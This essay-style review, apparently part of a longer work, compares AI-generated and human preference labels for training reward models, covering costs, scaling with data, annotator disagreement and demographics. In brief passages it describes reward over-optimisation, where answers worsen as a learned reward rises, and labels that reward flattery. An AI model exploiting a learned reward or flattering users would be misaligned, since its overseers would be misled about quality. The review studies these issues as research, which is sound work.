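*Constitutional AI* changed several things at once, so it did not show how AI labels compare with human labels of the same pairs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took existing datasets of human comparisons, had the PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then trained a policy against each reward model.

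The prompt for summaries explained what makes a good summary and asked the model to discuss the two candidates before choosing "1" or "2". Language models, especially small ones, often favour an answer because of its position, so the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a model's label costs about 6 cents per pair, using OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4. Each pair takes two runs, and each run uses about 830 input tokens at 3 cents per thousand and 61 output tokens at 6 cents per thousand. They estimated that a human label costs 67 cents, based on Google Cloud's price for having people classify a 304-word text. At $20 an hour, 67 cents pays for two minutes of work, and the estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts.

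Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful conversations. They preferred the policy trained on human labels to the starting model 73% and 64% of the time, respectively. When they compared the two trained policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful conversations. They rated 88% of that policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

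Part of the improvement over the starting model came from longer answers. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rates on summaries fell to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels, so the two methods were still about equal.

Two details limit how general the result is. PaLM 2 agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, which Lee and colleagues compare favourably with the 73% to 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found between people. But Lee's team had kept only pairs on which the annotator was very confident, and those are easier to judge. The judge was also much larger than the policy it helped to train, and a developer training its strongest model has no larger model to use. When the team used a judge of the same size as the policy, its agreement with people fell to 62.7%. Evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of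 the time, and the difference from the 71% achieved with the larger judge was not statistically significant.

On new human comparisons of summaries, the reward model trained on human labels picked the summary people preferred 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels did so 74.2% of the time. For helpful conversations, the gap was more than eight points. Yet people liked the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model equally. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness in training.

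AI feedback can also remove the need to collect labels repeatedly. In a variant of the experiment, the judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy was training, with no reward model in between, so there was no old dataset to replace. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from the usual method with a judge of the same size 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length.

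At 6 cents a pair, labelling the 100,000 general comparisons in the budget would cost $6,000. If the researchers' time stays at $100,000, the cost of the first round falls from $387,500 to $106,000. The labels become about 48 times cheaper, but the whole project becomes less than four times cheaper. The saving on expert work is larger. Even if each label cost 50 cents because the answers were long, the cost of the first round would fall from $962,500 to $105,000. But expert questions are also where developers find it hardest to tell whether the model's label is right.

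### Sending only some pairs to people

A developer can combine human and AI labels. The simplest way is to train on both, but when Lee and colleagues did this, the summaries were no better than with human labels alone. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method developed at the Allen Institute for AI for choosing which pairs people should judge.

The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs that both people and GPT-4 had labelled. They made many mixtures of the two kinds of labels, trained a reward model on each mixture, and recorded its score on RewardBench. They then fitted an equation that predicts the score from the kinds of pairs people had judged, such as those with long prompts or very similar answers. This let them estimate the score for a new mixture without training another reward model.

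The best mixture for MultiPref used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and beat the fully human dataset. In the illustrative expert budget, sending 37% of the pairs to people would reduce the cost of human labels from $500,000 to $185,000. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be just as hard for people as for models.

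The researchers needed both kinds of labels for the whole dataset before they could learn which human ones to leave out. They report similar results on other datasets, so a developer might be able to reuse the equation, but a first project would not get the full saving. The method also selects for a high score on RewardBench, which is a weak measure of general quality. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not consistently do better on seven newer tests.

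### Where fully automatic labelling fell short

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI ran the most detailed of these experiments on what people add. They gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets, nearly all of which contained text written by models. People carefully checked a small set. Language models then judged more pairs, using similar pairs that people had checked as examples. In each of eight rounds, the team looked for new pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. This stage produced about a million pairs, and the team then used models alone to sort the rest. It kept 26 million pairs and trained reward models that outscored every other open reward model it tested.

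In a controlled test on the first round, the researchers started with a reward model trained on a small set of good data and added new pairs that either models or people had filtered. Filtering by models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the models similar pairs that people had checked also helped, by 0.9 points.

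The annotation procedure made a large difference. In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also had a description of the task and a guide to what a good answer needed, and 74.2 when they had search engines, strong language models and a strict checking procedure. In these tests, the cheapest human comparisons were therefore only slightly better than AI labels, and the ones that clearly beat AI labels took more time and also relied on AI.

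The team then had models and people relabel pairs that annotators had already checked. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, models working alone agreed with the checked labels 75% of the time, and people without AI tools agreed 81% of the time. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63% and 76%. Models given both human guidance and similar checked examples reached 93% on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones, partly because the examples came from the same set of checked labels. The gap between models working alone and people matters most on subjective pairs, where it is larger, because objective answers can often be checked without asking for a preference.

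Liu and colleagues conclude that their success "relies heavily on human annotation" and that fully automatic curation alone gave unsatisfactory results. They could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 on the whole dataset, and the models of late 2026 are considerably better, so the gap between automatic and human-assisted curation may have narrowed. Measuring the change would require a new test of the same kind.

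The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) takes a more favourable view, concluding that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. But it cites the Google experiment for this, so it adds little independent support. The review treats AI labels as a possibly biased proxy for human labels, and describes recent work on correcting a large set of AI labels with a small set of human ones. In the simplest case, if a model prefers the longer answer 70% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time on a sample of the same pairs, the developer can estimate the bias and adjust for it. This works only for biases that show up in the human sample, so developers need fewer human comparisons but still need some.

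### What the labels inherit

A labelling model has usually learned from people's preferences before it judges anything. When Bai and colleagues had the labelling model explain its choices, they used one already trained with RLHF to be helpful, so its labels carried over some of the standards of earlier annotators. Those standards may include faults that Lambert lists, such as favouring an answer for its opening words, length or formatting, and rewarding flattery.

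The labels also reflect the choices of whoever writes the instructions. Anthropic's researchers say they chose their 16 principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a wider group should revise them. But anyone can read and criticise 16 sentences, which makes the principles easier to inspect than 100,000 human choices that nobody could read and summarise.

Lee and colleagues warn that the policy can inherit a labelling model's biases and amplify them. For uses such as medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating trained human experts as the standard. Liu and colleagues found that language models had strong biases that differed from model to model, particularly on questions with several good answers or none, and they combined the judgements of several models to reduce the effect of these biases.

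None of these teams measured whether AI labels vary less than those of a comparable group of people, but there is reason to expect that they do. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time, whereas three copies of one model that make the same mistakes are still right 75% of the time. Sampling different answers from the model does not necessarily help. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 write 16 explanations for each pair and averaged its judgements. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

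Researchers usually test AI labels by measuring how often they match human labels, but this test can also hide a loss of variety. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B on every pair. Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always picks A agrees with a random person 60% of the time. The model would score higher than a human annotator because it never picks the minority's answer.

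A reward model trained on those labels would learn that A always wins, while one trained on many human labels would learn that A wins 60% of the time. Labels that record a probability could avoid this, but only if a label of 60% means that about 60% of people would choose A. Bai and colleagues checked their model's probabilities and found them fairly accurate, but they used questions for which the researchers had already decided the right answer. Their test therefore measured how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, not whether the model could predict how a group of people would divide.

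## How much additional labels improve a reward model

Cheaper labels are useful only if training on more of them improves the reward model. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They then measured how often each model picked the same summary as the annotator on comparisons it had not seen. Doubling the number of comparisons raised this accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

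Going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels takes three doublings, which added about 3.3 points. If the trend held, another 5 points from data alone would take about 4.5 more doublings (5 / 1.1), or 23 times the data. That is about 1.5 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta collected for Llama 2. At the earlier budget's $2.88 per general comparison, which includes quality control and the labelling company's share, the extra labels would cost about $4.2 million. A reward model about seven times as large would give the same improvement if the trend for model size also held.

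Additional labels cannot improve a reward model's accuracy indefinitely, because annotators disagree. Two annotators on this project chose the same summary 72% of the time. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair of summaries, that split would be about 83 to 17, and a reward model that always picked the more popular summary would match a single annotator 83% of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible match rate would be only 72%. The real ceiling is somewhere in between, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

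### Experiments with simulated annotators

Measuring such trends with people is expensive, so several later studies replaced the annotators with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these, optimised answers against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored those answers.

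The smaller models barely beat chance, whatever their size, when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the final score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

More data also reduced over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. One way to optimise without training a policy is best-of-n sampling: the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows

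true score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β), and then falls. If extra comparisons halved β and left α alone, the peak would be twice as high and come at twice the value of d. In the experiment, the constants changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, so there was no simple formula for what extra labels buy.

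In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed that the largest achievable improvement grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and the developer optimises as far as the data justify. They treat the quality of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even perfect use of the labels can only find the best of those. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws improves the best one by less than the increase before. The best of 10 draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

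They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the learners, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest learner, the formula a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, but its forecasts are very different. Repeating the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take 150 million comparisons under the logarithm and about 1.2 billion under the square-root formula. With the larger learners and error-free labels, the results favoured the square-root formula.

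Unlike a group of people, a simulated annotator applies one consistent standard. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, about a third of them changed, and the same pattern appeared with a slightly looser fit. But random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, so this test doesn't show the effect of a bias that annotators share, such as a liking for long answers. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work. For now, the main reason to expect a similar curve with people is that the summarisation results have about the same shape, with a roughly constant gain per doubling of the labels.

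### Which labels are worth adding

How much new labels help also depends on what they cover. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. More data helped, and new prompts helped more than additional answers to the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their curve probably reflects the more effective way to add data.

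A policy may improve less than the reward model used to train it. Hou and colleagues found that a better reward model helped much less when they used it to train a policy than when they used it to pick the best of several answers. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four sampled answers per prompt, reinforcement learning raised the average score on five tests from 50.7 to 52.3. Much of their data had right and wrong answers, so the study is only partly about human preferences.

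In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their training data and got a reward model no better than the one they had started with. When they added curated pairs, the scores kept rising. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, beat the best previous open reward model, which was nearly nine times as large.

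Some of the discarded pairs were still useful, because a label that is reliably wrong can be reversed to give a correct one, provided that someone can tell it is wrong. Liu and colleagues took discarded pairs whose labels seemed to be reversed, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and added the pairs to the training set. The average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

Liu and colleagues also cite 2025 research by Wang and others in which reward models kept improving with more data on objective questions but not on subjective ones. By contrast, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports steady improvement with more data, and with larger models, on PRISM, a public dataset of individual participants' preferences. Its method learns several reward functions and weights them differently for each person, so it does not treat differences of taste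 as errors. How a reward model handles disagreement may therefore affect how much it gains from additional labels.

### How much information a comparison carries

Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so the 64,832 comparisons from the summarisation project contain at most about 8 kilobytes, the size of a plain-text file of some 1,300 words. A reward model with billions of parameters can presumably learn so much from these labels only because it starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

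Mistakes reduce the amount further. Suppose that one of two answers is really better, that it is equally likely to be either, and that an annotator identifies it with probability p. Then the label provides

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

An annotator who is right 82% of the time provides 0.32 bits of information per comparison, compared with 0.03 bits for one who is right 60% of the time. On a hard task, one careful annotator can therefore provide as much information as ten careless ones.

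InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs but contains at most 18.5 bits of information. Nine answers can always be sorted with 19 well-chosen comparisons, and the other 17 results follow from those.

A label can also reach the one-bit limit without being useful. If two answers mean the same thing, the choice between them is a coin toss, which carries a full bit but teaches the reward model nothing about quality. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative. A choice between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" is useless, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" gives the reward model information about the right answer.

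Their system, developed at Google DeepMind, is designed to find the second kind of pair. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers. The reward model has 100 slightly different scoring components, each of which predicts the winner of every possible pair. The system selects the pair where the 100 predictions vary most for judgement, and it updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 judgements. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000 judgements that the researchers had collected in advance on the starting model's answers.

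Asghari and colleagues project that with a million labels, their system would match the usual method with a billion, but they tested the usual method with only 200,000. A simulation based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and judged the results. Still, a tenfold reduction in the labels needed, within the range they tested, is large. It does not contradict the slow growth derived by Aouad and colleagues, whose proof assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the quality of the answers.

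### How many judgements show a small preference

Developers also need human comparisons to find out whether a model has improved. Suppose that people prefer a new model's answers to an old model's 52% of the time. The share measured from n independent judgements has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. The usual test has a 5% significance level, meaning that it reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, the 2-point gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). This gives

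n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.02²) = 4,900

The number falls quickly as the preference gets stronger:

| True preference | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |

A reward model combines evidence from similar pairs, so it does not need 4,900 judgements of every pair. But it is hard to tell whether extra labels have helped, because small gains in accuracy take many test comparisons to detect. Stiennon and colleagues gained 1.1 percentage points of accuracy from doubling their data. Detecting a gain of that size, for example from 70% to 71.1%, takes about 27,000 test comparisons for each model. Testing both models on the same comparisons reduces this number, by an amount that depends on how often the two models disagree.

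In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) applied the same formula to public votes from Chatbot Arena. Of the 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, six were within 10 points of an even split. The median gap among those six was 7.2 points, and detecting a gap of that size with 90% power takes about 500 judgements. Lee concludes that when a human evaluation finds no difference between two models, the reason is often that it collected too few judgements.

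Lee also proves that when one model's small advantage over another is spread over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing the judgements among them does much better than proportional sampling. This result applies to testing two finished models, so choosing informative pairs during training may still reduce the number of labels needed.

Lee argues less convincingly that MT-Bench, a curated benchmark with a fixed list of questions, produces clearer preferences than Chatbot Arena because results vary less from one prompt to the next. In Lee's tables, the median gap from an even split is smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than on Chatbot Arena (32.1), and a slightly larger share of MT-Bench comparisons are close. However, the MT-Bench data cover only 15 pairs of models, too few to settle the question.

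All these numbers assume independent judgements. Lee found almost no correlation between Chatbot Arena votes on the same prompt, but a paid annotator who makes hundreds of choices will bring the same tastes to all of them. If the correlation between one annotator's judgements is ρ, then m annotators can provide the equivalent of at most m/ρ independent judgements of what a wider population prefers, however many labels they produce. With 40 annotators, as at InstructGPT, and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the limit is 800. That is enough to detect a 55% preference but far too few to detect a 52% one.

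*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a similar limit. With a fixed number of annotators, some error remains even if each one provides unlimited labels, and only adding annotators can reduce it. A developer with money for 30,000 labels would therefore learn more about the public's preferences from 3,000 people making ten choices each than from 30 people making 1,000 each, although training and checking 3,000 people is much harder.

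### Three labels on one pair or one label on three pairs

A developer who can pay for three labels can collect all three on one pair or one on each of three pairs. If annotators are right 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, one label on each of three pairs provides 0.96 bits in total. Three labels on the same pair provide 0.65 bits, because the second and third partly repeat the first. Keeping only the majority vote reduces this to 0.58. Spreading the labels out is therefore usually better for training, and the OpenAI teams mostly did so, though for reasons of throughput and cost.

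A developer with several labels on the same pair can train on every label or only on the majority vote. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) compared these two methods for training a classifier, and the majority vote did better at every noise level tested. That makes sense when each example has a right answer, but a reward model is supposed to learn how often people prefer one answer to the other. If 69% of people prefer the first answer, a majority of three will choose it 77% of the time, and training on majority votes will produce a gap of about 1.2 between the two answers' scores instead of 0.8.

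Majority votes can also mislead when they are used to test models. Suppose that two models differ on eight questions. Model A gives the more popular answer on five where people split 55 to 45, and model B gives it on three where they split 95 to 5. Model A wins five to three when scored against the majority vote of a large panel. But model B pleases more people overall, because the popular answer satisfies 90% more of the people than the alternative on each of its three questions, and only 10% more on each of model A's five. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that for subjective judgements, scoring against one person at a time gives an unbiased estimate of how useful a model is, while scoring against a panel's majority vote does not.

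Averaging over many pairs can also hide a lot of disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, but they had more than two answers to choose from, so this figure is not directly comparable with those for summaries. Under the study's main rule for breaking ties, the crowdworkers and the experts favoured opposite answers on 29.8% of the comparisons. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order. A developer who only wants to find the best model can tolerate many unreliable labels, but a reward model learns from the individual comparisons.

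The summarisation project shows what repeated labels can achieve. Where enough annotators had judged the same pair, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators did so 77% of the time. A simple model of error predicts almost the same improvement. Assume that each pair has a hidden right answer, that annotators find it 82% of the time and researchers 84% of the time, and that everyone errs independently. These rates fit the agreement between two researchers (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73) and between a researcher and an annotator (0.82 × 0.84 + 0.18 × 0.16 ≈ 0.72). The majority of three annotators is then right 91% of the time, and the predicted agreement with a researcher is

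0.91 × 0.84 + 0.09 × 0.16 ≈ 0.78

The match may be partly luck, because the inputs come from different sets of comparisons. The 73% agreement between researchers was measured on pairs of summaries from one baseline model, while the 72% and 77% were measured on training comparisons that several annotators labeled.

The match also doesn't show that there was a right answer. The numbers would be the same if neither summary were better and, on every pair, 82% of annotators and 84% of researchers preferred the same one. We can't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste from agreement rates alone. Either way, even a very large panel would agree with a single researcher only 84% of the time.

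Discussion raised agreement more than voting did. Researchers agreed with each other on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, compared with at most about 80% without discussion. Much of their disagreement probably came from one researcher missing a detail, such as an invented fact, that the other could point out. They also all defined a summary's quality as how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who would read nothing else.

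Two people who disagree about how a chatbot should answer a question on abortion may not share such a definition, even if both read the answers carefully. Talking might explain why they differ without changing either person's choice. If they end up choosing the same answer, one may have been persuaded, or may just have given in.

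## Who the annotators are and when disagreement is more than error

An agreement rate shows how often two annotators choose the same answer, but not why they disagree. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, annotators could disagree for three reasons. A dog owner on Reddit writes that only one flea treatment, Comfortis, still works, but worries that it could harm the dogs. Summary A wrongly includes Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to, but mentions the worry about harm. Summary B avoids the error but omits the worry.

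An annotator who reads too quickly may pick A by mistake because they missed the error. Another may notice the error and still pick A because the worry about harm seems to be the point of the post. The project told annotators that capturing a post's essence mattered more than accuracy, but warned them that there were no fixed rules for trading one off against the other, so this disagreement comes from an unclear task. A third annotator may find the summaries equally good and prefer the way A reads. That is a matter of taste, and with a question about religion or politics it could be a matter of values.

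### What separates mistakes from differences in values

Annotators tend to correct mistakes when someone points out the detail they missed. Better instructions, or a clearer question from the user, should reduce disagreement that comes from an unclear task. Differences in values and taste can remain after the mistakes are corrected and the task is clarified. These differences are also partly predictable, because knowing who is judging helps to predict the choice, whereas anyone could make a random slip.

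*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that predicts each annotator's rating of how offensive a text is and which group the text targets, then uses both to estimate how members of that group would rate it. The model was 22% better at predicting individual ratings than one that ignored differences between annotators, and 33% better at predicting how widely the ratings would vary. Random mistakes could not produce those gains, but consistent habits could, such as one person's tendency to use the top of the scale. Members of the targeted group often disagreed with the majority, and the model was also 22% better at predicting their combined rating.

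A majority vote easily hides disagreement between a small group of annotators and the rest. If a tenth of annotators belong to the group that a remark targets, and three annotators picked at random judge each remark, then none of the three belongs to the group on about 73% of remarks, and its members form a majority on fewer than 3%. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), a paper on labelling hate speech and emotions, gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowdworkers, most of whom are younger.

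Where annotators disagree can also help show whether the disagreement is more than error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a set of posts that annotators labeled hateful, offensive or normal, and reports that 42.6% of all disagreement was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. If the disagreement came only from errors spread evenly across the three pairs of categories, that share would be about a third, so such errors don't fully explain it. Annotators may draw the line between hateful and offensive in different places because they hold different views about hate, or because the instructions left the line vague.

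In the same study, ordinary classifiers were right about 80% of the time on posts where annotators agreed and 58% of the time where they disagreed. Predicting each annotator's labels separately widened this gap from 22 points to 28, so the gains that *When the Majority is Wrong* reports from this approach may not carry over to other datasets.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) recommends treating disagreement differently depending on the task. When annotators mark the parts of speech in a sentence, they usually disagree because the guidelines are unclear, and an adjudicator can settle it. When they judge offensive language, the paper recommends measuring the disagreement instead of forcing everyone to agree. Chatbots get both requests where an adjudicator could settle a disagreement and requests where the disagreement should be measured.

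### Why people disagree about chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair of answers. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed.

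They then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded what might have caused each dispute. A pair could have several causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about an answer that contains errors because one notices them and another doesn't, or because they differ on how much the errors matter. In 20% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref, both answers were refusals but declined in different ways.

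Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and when three of them coded the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately. They also coded only disputed pairs, so the table doesn't show whether differences in length are less common where annotators agree.

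In their next experiment, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on every annotator's label gave scores about as far apart on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. In theory, it should give two answers similar scores when people are divided. The researchers also tried using small gaps between scores to identify the pairs that strongly divided annotators. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model trained on all the MultiPref labels reached 0.44. A reward model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each answer reached 0.62, which is still far from reliable, and was about as accurate at picking the preferred answer.

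AI feedback had a similar problem. A language-model judge named a winner about as often when MultiPref annotators disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). On ambiguous questions, a language-model judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations, but only 6.9 to answers that asked what the user meant. Labels from such a judge could therefore discourage a model from asking clarifying questions.

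### Who labelled the early datasets

Twenty-one annotators on the summarisation project answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Two-thirds of respondents were under 40, nobody was 60 or older, and 85% had a university degree.

Nineteen of InstructGPT's roughly 40 annotators answered a demographic survey. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 89% had a degree. Each respondent makes up about 5% of the sample, and the annotators who did not reply may differ from those who did.

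The preferences of researchers and customers, as well as annotators, shaped InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues point out that they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Most of the customers whose prompts they used came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, which tilted it towards people those employees knew. About 96% of the data was in English.

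The team wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic group. It relied on its screening test, in which it looked for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers, both on which answers were better and on which texts were sensitive.

A test like this filters out careless people, but it can also filter out people whose views differ from the researchers'. Suppose a test has 40 questions. On each of 30 questions, every applicant has an 85% chance of matching the researchers' answer. The other 10 depend on a value judgment, such as how far a joke about religion may go. On each of those, applicants who share the researchers' view have a 90% chance of matching, and applicants who hold the opposite view have a 10% chance. With a pass mark of 75%, about 98% of the applicants who share the view pass, compared with about 8% of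 those who hold the opposite view. If 40% of applicants hold the opposite view, only about 5% of those who pass will hold it.

The effect on InstructGPT is unknown, and one result doesn't fit this account. Annotators whom the team hired without a screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators. If screening had made the group much more uniform, the screened annotators should have agreed more often, although the two groups may have judged different pairs.

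### What InstructGPT's held-out tests measured

Ouyang and colleagues tested in two ways whether their results would hold for people whose labels they had not used. In one test, they split their annotators into five groups and held out each group in turn, training reward models on the other four and testing them on the held-out group. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out annotators 69.6% of the time.

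The small drop shows that the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular annotators. But it is weak evidence about the public, because the held-out annotators came from the same two suppliers, passed the same screening test and worked under the same instructions.

The average also hides disagreement on the prompts where values matter most. Only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for an opinion, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. If an outside group preferred the opposite answer on every opinion prompt but otherwise chose like the training annotators, the reward model's accuracy on those prompts would fall from 72.4% to 27.6%, but its overall accuracy would fall by only 3.4 points. The drop in the actual test was 2.8 points. Even a large difference of opinion would therefore have barely changed the test result, though the drop doesn't show that the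 held-out annotators had different opinions.

In the other test, the unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, about as often as the training annotators did. These people also came from the same suppliers, and the comparison was easy. The training annotators had preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, so people with quite different tastes could have made the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and call for work on broader groups and on prompts where people disagree.

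### How models compare with public opinion

One way to study a broader group is to compare models with opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options for each question with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

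Their measure takes account of how far apart the options are. For a question with N options in order, it is

similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where the distance is the smallest average number of steps needed to turn one set of answers into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always picks the next of four options, the similarity is 0.67. If the model always picks the opposite end, it is 0.

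On most topics, the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback matched it less well than models without that training, and shifted towards the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy people. For example, davinci, an early OpenAI model without this training, had a similarity of 0.77 to both very conservative and very liberal Americans. text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, had a similarity of 0.66 to very conservative Americans and 0.71 to very liberal ones.

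The trained model was therefore further from both ends of the political range, but its distance from the conservative end grew about twice as much. This was partly because it had lost the spread of opinion that exists within any group. For instance, it gave Joe Biden more than 99% approval.

The study does not show that the annotators caused these changes, since the instructions and prompts also affected training. People aged 65 and over were among the groups that the models represented worst, and no annotator in either of OpenAI's surveys was that old. But models without human feedback also represented them badly, so the annotators' ages cannot fully explain this. The models are also several generations old, and picking an option in a survey is different from answering a user at length.

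### What a wider range of people want

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of live conversations from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the US and UK censuses by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", with no instructions about what made an answer good.

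The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants were paid £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, which came to only about £16,000 in total. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages between 86 and 89. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings spread widely around an average of 54. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular answers, so asking people about their principles is not a substitute for observing their choices.

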